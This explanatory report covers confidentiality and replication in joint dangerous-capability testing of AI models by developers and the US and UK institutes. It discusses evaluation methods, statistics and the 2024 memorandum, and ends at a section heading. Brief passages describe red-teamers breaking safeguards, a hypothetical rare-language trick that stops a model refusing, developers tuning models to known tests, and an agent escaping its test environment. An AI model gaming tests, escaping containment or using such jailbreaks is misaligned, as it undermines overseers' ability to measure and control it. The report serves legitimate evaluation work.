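# Confidentiality agreements for joint dangerous-capability evaluation by AI developers and governments

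## What is kept secret in a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what agreements govern

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. These evaluations usually cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run these tests before releasing a new one. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run their own.

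Neither a company nor a government can do the whole evaluation alone. The company has the model and knows how it was trained, and governments have people who know how weapons programmes work. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run tests on national-security matters, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. It added that no outsider could verify the tests that companies ran on themselves. So the two sides exchange models, methods and results that each would rather keep to itself. They have published few of the agreements that govern these exchanges. Outsiders therefore rely on evidence of very different grades: published texts, remarks by officials and companies about unpublished texts, and inferences, such as that if two institutes tested the same unreleased model in the same month,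 some document presumably allowed it.

### How evaluators test a model

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) briefly describes the four techniques that make up most of the work.

A question set is the type of evaluation that takes the fewest resources. The evaluator asks the model fixed questions and counts the correct answers. A harmless question might be why a yeast culture stops growing when the room gets cold. The British institute asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets run automatically and produce scores that evaluators can compare across models. But they are shallow, and the institute uses them mainly to decide what to investigate further.

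A more thorough evaluation often involves expert red-teaming. Specialists talk freely with the model and adjust their approach based on its answers, both to find out what information it can provide and to break its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse). A harmless example would be a teacher trying to persuade a tutoring program to reveal exam answers it has instructions to withhold.

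In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of booking a flight to the Associated Press in November 2026, for *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, he said, and a tester who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake along the way. The log of steps is therefore part of the result, and disclosing it reveals much more than disclosing a score.

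An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its taxonomy of biological evaluations describes the usual design as a controlled trial, on computers or in a laboratory, in which the comparison group has existing tools such as internet search. For example, a study could ask sixty beginners to revive baker's yeast from a dried packet, half of them with a chatbot and half with a search engine, and count the live cultures in each group.

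Measuring uplift requires a comparison group of people working without the model. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British institute worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, whose experts scored language models on the separate tasks that make up a cyberattack. The institute noted that nobody had measured people doing those tasks without a model, so the exercise could suggest uplift but could not show its size. It also warned that the models of the time were wrong so often that they might make a novice perform worse. Uplift studies include the missing comparison, but they require recruiting, training and supervising human participants, so they are the hardest kind of evaluation to repeat with new data to check the result.

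Secrecy also matters because testers often work with a more dangerous model than the public will get. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators run many biological tests on a model that has finished training but does not yet have its safeguards.

### The two government institutes

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the summit at Bletchley Park. It replaced a temporary Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but the government also announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a change,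 because a year earlier the institute had been publishing experiments on biased career advice. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department that housed the institute and moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In what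 follows, CAISI refers to the body under all three names.

The centre's testing remit stayed almost word for word the same after its latest renaming. Both the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* and NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, direct it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Its circumstances have changed more. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

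UK AISI is not a regulator and disclaims responsibility for any decision to release a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In practice, both need a developer's consent to see a model before its public release, so the wording of the agreements matters a great deal.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Testers and developers keep things back for at least four reasons, and terms that suit one can be useless for another.

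The first reason for secrecy is that a result or method could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by this danger. The research question, the participants' backgrounds and the main findings can normally be made public. Detailed methods and fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of who might attack and how) are shared only within trusted networks of agencies, researchers and other developers. A particular model's weaknesses are shared only with those who need them to make a decision. This last restriction can end when the developer has fixed the weakness or after a set time, and the brief suggests twelve months.

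The right tier also depends on the test's result. The brief recommends that evaluators normally name the model they tested, but not if they found an exploitable weakness that could raise biological risk. Anyone drafting an agreement before the test therefore has to provide for different possible results. The tiers are recommendations from discussions among member firms and outside experts, who did not agree on everything. Many of the experts wanted evaluators to publish how they had enhanced a model to draw out its abilities, but the brief recommends sharing the details only within trusted networks because there was no consensus. Some also argued for more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the evidence to check the claim.

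Commercial secrecy protects the developer from its competitors. For example, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities, the numbers it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to the next without meaning to. A software patch does not end the need for this kind of secrecy. The remedies are non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and access limited to what the task requires. Charnock and colleagues think these would probably be enough, based largely on practice in other industries. Competition law can also limit what rival companies may tell each other, even when they are willing, as the UK Department for Science, Innovation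 and Technology noted in 2023.

Evaluators may also need to keep the test itself secret, even if its questions are harmless. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. If an evaluator publishes its questions and answers, they can end up in that text, and a later model may score well because its training data included the answers. A developer could also tune a model to a test it knew in advance. The UK AI Safety Institute says it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A government may therefore need to withhold the test from the company whose model it is testing, and a contract that protects only the developer's information does not cover this.

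Last, the law may classify the information. Testing whether a model gives correct advice about a weapon requires an answer key, and for some weapons the key is a state secret. American law is especially strict about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts design data from the moment they exist, and the government reads the Act as covering data that private parties produce. On that reading, a model's answer to a test question could be restricted. A company and an institute cannot waive such a rule by agreement. Only the authority that controls the information can release it, and until it does, the company's engineers may be unable to see which of their model's answers were correct.

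A single finding can fall under several of these headings. For example, a government team might discover that writing a request in a rare language stops an unreleased model from refusing it. The trick would help an attacker until the developer fixes it, and what it reveals about the safeguards' design may remain a trade secret for years afterwards.

### The instruments and whom they bind

Five legal or quasi-legal forms recur in this field.

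| Instrument | What it is | Whom it binds | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | A written statement of what the parties intend to do together | The bodies that sign, often two governments or two agencies | Usually good faith; courts do not normally enforce it |
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | A contract to keep specified information secret and use it only for a stated purpose | The signatories and, through them, their staff | A lawsuit for breach |
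| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | A US contract form that lets a federal laboratory work with a company and protect its information | The laboratory and its partner | Contract, with a federal statute behind it |
| Industry membership agreement | Terms that firms accept towards one another when they join a body or scheme | The member firms | Whatever the text provides, which may be no more than exclusion |
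| Classification | A government's decision that disclosure would harm national security | Everyone whom the secrecy laws cover, including people who signed no contract | Criminal penalties and loss of security clearance |

CAISI uses more than one type of agreement. NIST lists an MoU with the General Services Administration, another federal agency, and a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit. An agreement's label is only a rough guide to how binding it is, because parties can write binding clauses into an MoU and very loose ones into a contract.

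Most of the difficulty in joint testing comes from what the table's third column shows. A contract binds only those who sign it, so if a developer gives a model to CAISI under a contract, that contract gives UK AISI no duty of secrecy and no right to see anything. An MoU between the two institutes does not solve this problem, because they cannot promise each other information that belongs to the developer. Joint work needs the developer's permission, either in one contract that names both institutes or in two compatible contracts.

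### What an agreement has to settle

Whatever its form, an agreement on confidential testing has to deal with access, permitted use, onward disclosure and publication.

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access also gives them some of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access gives them all the internals and lets them retrain the model. Information can include the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Time is often short. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term, which leaves the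 parties to decide what access to agree on.

Permitted-use terms define what a recipient may do with what it learns. In the case of the rare-language trick, they determine whether the government team may try it on a rival company's model, and whether a rival that hears of it may use it to repair its own product or to learn how the first company builds its safeguards. A clause that requires only confidentiality does not settle these questions, because all of these uses are possible without a leak.

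Onward disclosure means passing information to someone who is not a party to the agreement, such as an allied government, another ministry or a contractor who runs the laboratory. In joint evaluation, the clause covering this is the most important, because a second team is by definition someone other than the original recipient. Agreements tend to treat publication separately, setting out who sees the draft, who can remove material and how long they may take. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute's policy was to publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. Those restrictions correspond fairly closely to three of the four reasons for secrecy. The institute's rule on its own methods addresses the fourth, the worry that disclosure would spoil the tests.

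### Voluntary sharing and incident reporting

Laws increasingly require AI companies to report incidents, but these laws mostly would not bring test results to governments. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and concerns risks that have not yet materialised. Incident reporting starts when a specific event meets a legal definition and the company informs an authority. It is generally compulsory, although a company may also report voluntarily. The brief treats incident response, the work of containing the damage, as separate from both.

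The brief also warns against requiring a company to report a weakness to a regulator because it described that weakness in a sharing forum, since companies would then describe fewer weaknesses. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for the FMF's members because it keeps a large class of safety information in channels they control. The brief does not measure how much sharing a reporting duty would deter.

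Dangerous-capability results sit mostly on the voluntary side of this line. An agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into someone's server is an incident by most definitions. A high score on a virology question set, or a trial in which novices did much better with a model than without, is a finding about what could happen. Under the brief's proposal, such warning signs would be reported voluntarily. Unless another rule requires the company to disclose the evaluation, a government learns the result only if it ran the test or the company has agreed to tell it.

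## What a second team needs to replicate a confidential evaluation

"Replicate" can mean several different activities, and an agreement that permits one may not permit the others. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which an expert committee of the US National Academies wrote at Congress's request, is a standard source for definitions.

### Three ways to check a result

Suppose a team puts 100 biology questions to an unreleased model, and the model gets 30 right. A second team could do a re-analysis by marking the saved answers again. The Academies call this reproducibility, which they define as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis. Re-analysis can expose a bug in the marking or a doubtful answer key, but it can't show whether the model would give the same answers again.

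To find that out, the second team has to ask the model the questions again and collect new answers. This is replication. In the Academies' definition, two studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data, replicate if their results agree within the uncertainty of the system. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a new run produces new data even if the questions and the code stay the same. (In a trial with human participants, new data means new people.)

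The second team could also test the same idea by another method, such as writing its own questions or watching beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's advice. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) uses the term "conceptual replicability" for testing the same hypothesis with a new experimental design. If the model still does badly, the conclusion doesn't depend on quirks of the original 100 questions. If it does well, the disagreement is hard to interpret because so much changed at once. The Academies' definition of replicability also covers this kind of study, so a statement that one institute "replicated" another's finding could refer to either kind of study.

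Joint testing, in which two bodies coordinate their work on the same model, need not involve any of this. One institute may test biology while the other tests cyberattacks, so neither checks the other's work. Parallel testing is looser still, because each body tests the model in its own way and they don't compare set-ups. If both find the model safe, that is somewhat reassuring, but if they disagree, they can't work out why.

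A team that only reads another team's report measures nothing new. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a classification in which a written description, without data or code, supports only the minimal kind of reproducibility. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a demanding standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, but they concede in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the first team may have used private models, software or tests.

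### Six requirements

When two teams get different results, the cause may be the model, the way they questioned it, the test, the marking or chance. The second team can tell these causes apart only if it can hold each one fixed or at least compare it across the teams. Agreement is informative only if the teams could have disagreed, and disagreement is useful only if someone with the power to act hears of it. Six requirements follow.

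The first four items overlap with the record-keeping advice in STREAM and in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That network has ten members, including Britain and the United States. Such advice is new. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

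1. The second team needs the same model version, with the same safeguards on or off. Otherwise a difference between two products can pass for a difference between two measurements. A model that refuses a question may score the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Nor can anyone assume that safeguards always lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues note that versions with safeguards sometimes score higher, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also does some damage. The company hosting the model matters too, since hosts may compress a model or limit how much text it can take in.

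2. It needs the full protocol: prompts, tools, randomness settings, number of attempts, and the effort the first team spent on drawing out the model's abilities. Without these, a low score could mean a weak model or a half-hearted test.

3. It needs the test items and the scoring rules. Two scores can carry the same name and measure different things. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a published test of laboratory procedures. OpenAI replaced its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones when testing its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. A team that ran the published version would get a number that it couldn't compare with OpenAI's.

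4. It needs the first team's item-level results, meaning the outcome on each question and preferably the model's full answer. Totals can match by accident: two runs that each score 30 out of 100 might not have a single correct answer in common. The National Academies recommend sharing the output of any step that involves chance and that nobody could reproduce exactly, which covers a language model's answers. The international network's guidance calls summary statistics insufficient on their own and tells evaluators to retain full logs. Retaining a log is of course different from giving it to another team.

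5. The second team has to be independent of both the first team and the developer. Otherwise the two results may agree only because they share a mistake. As the National Academies point out, a second run of faulty code may simply produce the same wrong answer. Pressure to agree can also be subtle. The international network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find a broken set-up, but a team that keeps adjusting until it matches the developer's number hasn't confirmed that number.

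6. The second team needs the right to report a disagreement to someone who can act on it. If it has no such right, outsiders can't tell whether its silence means agreement or a gag. STREAM asks developers to describe notable disagreements over how to interpret results. For details too sensitive to publish, it recommends that an independent body, such as a government institute, see them and make a public statement. Such a statement is worth much less if the developer can veto it.

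The requirements for a full protocol and for independence are hard to meet at once, because a team that copies everything may copy the errors and a team that writes its own software may introduce new differences. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* distinguishes checks that use the original code from checks that reimplement the experiment. A careful second team would do both, starting with the original code to confirm that it can obtain the first result before changing anything.

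### A worked example: 100 questions, two scores

Suppose both teams run the same 100 questions on what they believe is the same model. The first team gets a score of 30 and the second gets 45. They exchange only these totals.

With nothing else to go on, a statistician would treat the runs as separate samples. The pooled success rate is 37.5%, so

z = (0.45 − 0.30) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/100) ≈ 2.2

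The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. If the two set-ups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.03).

But the samples aren't separate, because both teams asked the same questions. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions on which the runs differ, since the rest don't show which set-up did better. It counts the questions on which only the first run succeeded and those on which only the second did, then divides the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum. Many different patterns fit the totals of 30 and 45, including these two.

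| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs right | 25 | 5 |
| Only the second team's run right | 20 | 40 |
| Only the first team's run right | 5 | 25 |
| Both runs wrong | 50 | 30 |
| McNemar z | 15/√25 = 3.0 | 15/√65 ≈ 1.9 |
| p | about 0.003 | about 0.06 |

In pattern A, the p-value is roughly a tenth of the one calculated from the totals, so the evidence for a real difference is stronger. In pattern B, the evidence is weaker than the totals indicated, and the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The teams need item-level results to tell which pattern they have, so exchanging summaries is not enough.

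Pattern B is more worrying, despite its higher p-value. Two independent runs would share about 13 or 14 correct answers by chance (30% of 45), but these share only 5. Something seems to be making each set-up fail where the other succeeds. Perhaps one team's version refused the questions about pathogens, while the other team's software misread numerical answers. In that case both scores are too low, and averaging them to 37.5 would be a mistake.

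The McNemar test requires only a list of question numbers with each answer marked right or wrong. Finding the cause of a difference in results takes more information, and the two teams would have to inspect their records together.

| Possible cause | What the teams compare | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model identifier, date, host, safeguards | Refusals bunched on sensitive topics |
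| Sampling | Randomness settings, number of attempts, rule for combining attempts | Successes that move to different questions on a rerun |
| Prompting | Exact text sent, tools, reasoning effort, length limits | Answers cut short or in the wrong format |
| Grader | Answer key, marking rules, any model used for marking | The same answer marked right by one team and wrong by the other |

It makes sense to check the grader first, because each team can mark the other's saved answers without running the model. If the gap in scores remains, the teams can confirm that they tested the same version of the model, then rerun each set-up several times to see how much its score varies between runs. They can then swap prompts, changing one thing at a time. NIST has used statistical models on results from 22 language models to estimate how hard each question is, which could help the teams see whether the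 gap comes from a particular kind of question.

A pass mark would exaggerate the disagreement between the two teams. Suppose the parties had agreed in advance that a score below 40 rules out a dangerous level of knowledge. One team would then report that the model is safe and the other that it might not be, even if their scores were 39 and 41. The National Academies similarly warn against accepting a replication only if both studies reach statistical significance. They recommend comparing the whole distributions of results.

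### How much the set-up changes a score

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a case in which identical copies of the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. That 14.9-point gap is almost exactly the same as the one in the example. The two evaluation programs used different prompt templates and different rules for picking the answer out of the model's text.

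Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the rule for reporting a score. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate ranged from 13.3% to 34.2% depending on what counted as a pass. They also audited 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

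A capable model can score badly if the prompt is poorly matched to it. In *Augur* (2026), the same fine-tuned model scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the prompt its developers had trained it to use. The exact figures mean little because there were only 11 cases. With the generic prompt, models failed because they gave answers that weren't among the five permitted.

Agent tasks add another source of variation, the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds it the results and determines when it stops. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14. GPT-5.5's score varied by only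 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. The results contradicted Starace's preregistered prediction that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. One scaffold had different browsing tools, so tools may account for part of the effect.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects bigger gaps from public leaderboards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another on a set of software-repair tasks. These striking cases were collected for a position paper, though, so they don't show how large a typical gap is. Some gaps are also just noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model went from 11 successes to 13 on the same 15 tasks when it was rerun with identical settings.

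Other studies found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold mainly changed the cost, though 13 trials failed because two of the scaffolds and the grader used different copies of a program. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), only one of 24 combinations of model and set-up produced a significant change on a test of factual knowledge. A biology question set is probably closer to that test than to a coding task, so I expect prompts and graders to matter more for it than scaffolds.

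A longer test wouldn't remove the dependence on scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see how reliably they rank models. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark rises only as far as

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds]

σ²(model) measures lasting differences between models, and σ²(model × scaffold) measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. Adding tasks shrinks neither term. In Hardy and colleagues' data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its total. A team that sees only totals would miss this change. An exact rerun therefore tests only one combination of model and scaffold. To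 learn what the model could do when others use it, the second team also has to try a scaffold of its own.

Public evaluations are rarely repeated by a second team. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The paper also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that a second team would need for a rerun. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found third-party evaluations in only 8 of 40 reports on open-weight models, even though anyone can download and test these models.

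Confidential exchanges could give a second team more than public reports do, because a developer can tell a government institute things that it wouldn't publish. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as the national institutes. The agreements determine whether those details include item-level results and whether an institute may pass them to a second team.

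## The 2024 partnership between the US and UK institutes

CAISI is the obvious second team for a British test result, and UK AISI for an American one. Their governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, when both institutes were about five months old. The memorandum covers joint testing and information sharing, so it is the natural place to look for a right to see the other institute's results.

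### The published text

The public text, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is a note that "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. Two weeks after the signing, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, made a statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), which lists the same activities and adds no terms. The signed memorandum may contain more, so any remark about what it lacks applies only to the summary.

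The institutes intend to develop "a shared approach to model evaluations", including methods, infrastructure and processes. This is the most useful clause for replication, because teams with common software and marking rules can compare their results. But a shared approach is looser than a shared protocol, so both institutes could agree that a model should get several attempts at each task and still use different prompts and numbers of attempts. Some of the infrastructure has spread without any confidential agreement. UK AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

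The institutes also intend to carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, where secrecy causes the least trouble because anyone can get access. They soon went further, and in November 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that the two had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release. The summary neither requires nor forbids such a test, which could hardly have happened without Anthropic's cooperation.

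The two sides agreed to collaborate on technical research, partly to bring their countries' policies closer. They agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges, a commitment that a single meeting could satisfy. Exchanges might matter more than this wording suggests, because a tester who spends six months at the other institute learns habits that nobody writes into a protocol, such as how long to keep trying when a model fails. She could not take a developer's secrets home, though. UK AISI's own staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026.

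Finally, the two governments intend to build similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international testing standards.

Officials described the arrangement in bolder terms than the summary or the clause on sharing. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they said the institutes would "work seamlessly" and both countries would be "sharing vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models.

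### What the sharing clause permits

The institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", which could include questions, logs and results, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Any contract that either institute has signed therefore takes precedence over the MoU. If a developer's contract with UK AISI forbids onward disclosure, the partnership gives CAISI no right to the result, and UK AISI complies with the MoU by withholding it.

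The summary also contains no commitment to negotiate contracts that allow sharing, so the institutes could comply with it for years while signing contracts that leave them very little to exchange.

The reference to national laws matters because governments can change the rules suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national" (The National, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, 2026). A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, and in the same exchange a minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested both models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An earlier order could have prevented those tests. A similar order covering technical details or test results would oblige CAISI to refuse a British request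 even if the developer wanted to help.

### A worked case: a biological finding in an unreleased model

Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off and finds that the model can spot a beginner's mistakes in a laboratory procedure that has dangerous uses. CAISI hears about the finding and asks for the test questions, the model's answers and the scores.

UK AISI would have to work out which materials and results it is free to share with CAISI. It wrote the questions and marking rules itself, but the answers came from a company's unreleased product. Its contract with the company may well treat the answers as confidential, and could treat the score the same way. Whether UK AISI can share them then depends on a contract that CAISI has not signed and may never have seen.

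| If the developer's contract with UK AISI... | CAISI can expect... |
|---|---|
| forbids all onward disclosure | no result, though perhaps UK AISI's own questions and marking rules |
| allows disclosure with the developer's consent | whatever the developer agrees to release, when it agrees |
| allows disclosure to the US government | whatever UK AISI chooses to send |

Even under the most permissive contract, UK AISI could send CAISI a single paragraph stating that the model gave useful advice on most of the questions, and nothing in the summary would entitle CAISI to more. CAISI could not tell from that paragraph whether a lenient marker had inflated the score or which questions the model had answered well.

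Even under the strictest contract, UK AISI might be able to send CAISI its questions without the results. CAISI could then put them to the same model under its own contract with the developer and collect its own data. This would fail if CAISI couldn't get the same version of the model with its safeguards off, or if the questions were too sensitive to send. The timing could also reveal confidential information, since a sudden batch of biology questions would suggest that UK AISI had found something. If CAISI got a different score, the two teams could not compare the model's answers to find out why.

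CAISI could also ask the developer for the finding. A UK AISI staff member explains in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute gives its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The developer could pass the finding on without anyone's permission, at least if UK AISI had placed no restriction on it. This may well be the quickest route, but CAISI would depend on the company's account of an unwelcome result.

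### Terms missing from the summary

The summary creates no duty to share, because it lists only what the institutes "intend" to do. It sets no common protocol and no deadline for answering a request. It names nobody to settle disputes, such as a complaint from CAISI that UK AISI is reading a contract too strictly, or a disagreement between the two about whether a model is dangerous. It also has no rules on what a recipient may do with information, such as whether CAISI could pass a British finding to another US agency.

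It doesn't mention replication either. The closest it comes is the joint testing exercise, which need not involve any.

Some of these gaps may exist only in the summary of the 2024 memorandum. The US and UK signed a later agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, in September 2025. Its full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, has provisions on legal status, amendment and withdrawal, and the 2024 memorandum may have similar ones.

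There were also reasons to keep the agreement loose in April 2024. The institutes were new and had done little testing, and a vague text let them start at once. But an institute whose request is refused cannot cite anything in the published terms to challenge the refusal.

### Classified channels

Britain and the United States have much older arrangements for exchanging secrets. They have shared signals intelligence under the UKUSA agreement since 1946 and nuclear-weapons information under the Mutual Defence Agreement since 1958. Both also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

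The institutes could use such arrangements to share a finding that they would not put in an ordinary email. The British government would classify the biological result and send it over a secure network to American officials with the right clearance and a need to know. Secrecy law would then govern how those officials handle the result, which the MoU summary does not cover.

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to improving how they share information on AI security, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The summary of the US-UK agreement names no such channel, but the US and UK could presumably use the same route, since both belong to the Five Eyes. UK AISI also has staff who came from the intelligence agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that a former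 chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025.

However, if UK AISI has promised a developer to tell nobody, telling a cleared American official through a secure channel still breaks that promise unless the contract makes an exception for national security. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so a classified finding could also end up with an intelligence agency and never reach the testers who could repeat the work. And an intelligence report normally gives conclusions rather than the logs a second team would need.

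A nuclear finding may have to be classified, but for a biological finding that the developer could fix within weeks, an ordinary contract permitting disclosure to both institutes would probably be more useful than classification.

### New governments and a second memorandum

Both governments that made the agreement were out of office within ten months of signing it. President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking power in January 2025. That order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Its repeal removed one source of information that the American side might have shared.

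The institutes' priorities moved closer together when both were renamed in 2025. Kyle had turned the British institute towards security, and the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But CAISI also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Those governments include Britain's, so UK AISI's testing partner had become an advocate for the companies whose models both institutes test.

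The Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025, which also covers nuclear power and quantum computing, addresses the partnership again in one clause.

| | 2024 MoU (published summary) | 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shared approach to evaluations; at least one joint exercise on a public model | Best practices in measurement and standards; better understanding of advanced models |
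| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |
| Information | Share across all activities, subject to laws and contracts | No specific term for the institutes |
| Legal force | Stated as intentions | Expressly not legally binding |
| Withdrawal | Nothing in the summary | Written notice, taking effect after 180 days if the parties can't agree on a date |

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" fits the text better than "strengthens". Work on measurement could eventually make results easier to repeat, and the clause on staff is firmer than before, but the deal omits joint tests and information sharing. The older MoU should still cover both, since the deal states that it does not affect existing agreements.

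The deal also tied the institutes to a trade negotiation, because it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement. Before the end of 2025, the United States suspended the deal, including its plan to improve the measurement of AI models, because it wanted more from the trade talks. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* cites a Financial Times report that British rules on food and industrial goods were among the American complaints. Work tentatively resumed in February 2026, with talks about nuclear technology, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. In October, Kirkwood (2026) still called the revival partial in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

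None of this formally changed the 2024 MoU. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the institutes "technically" have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, which suggests that the agreement still exists but is little used.

### Money, staff and who depends on whom

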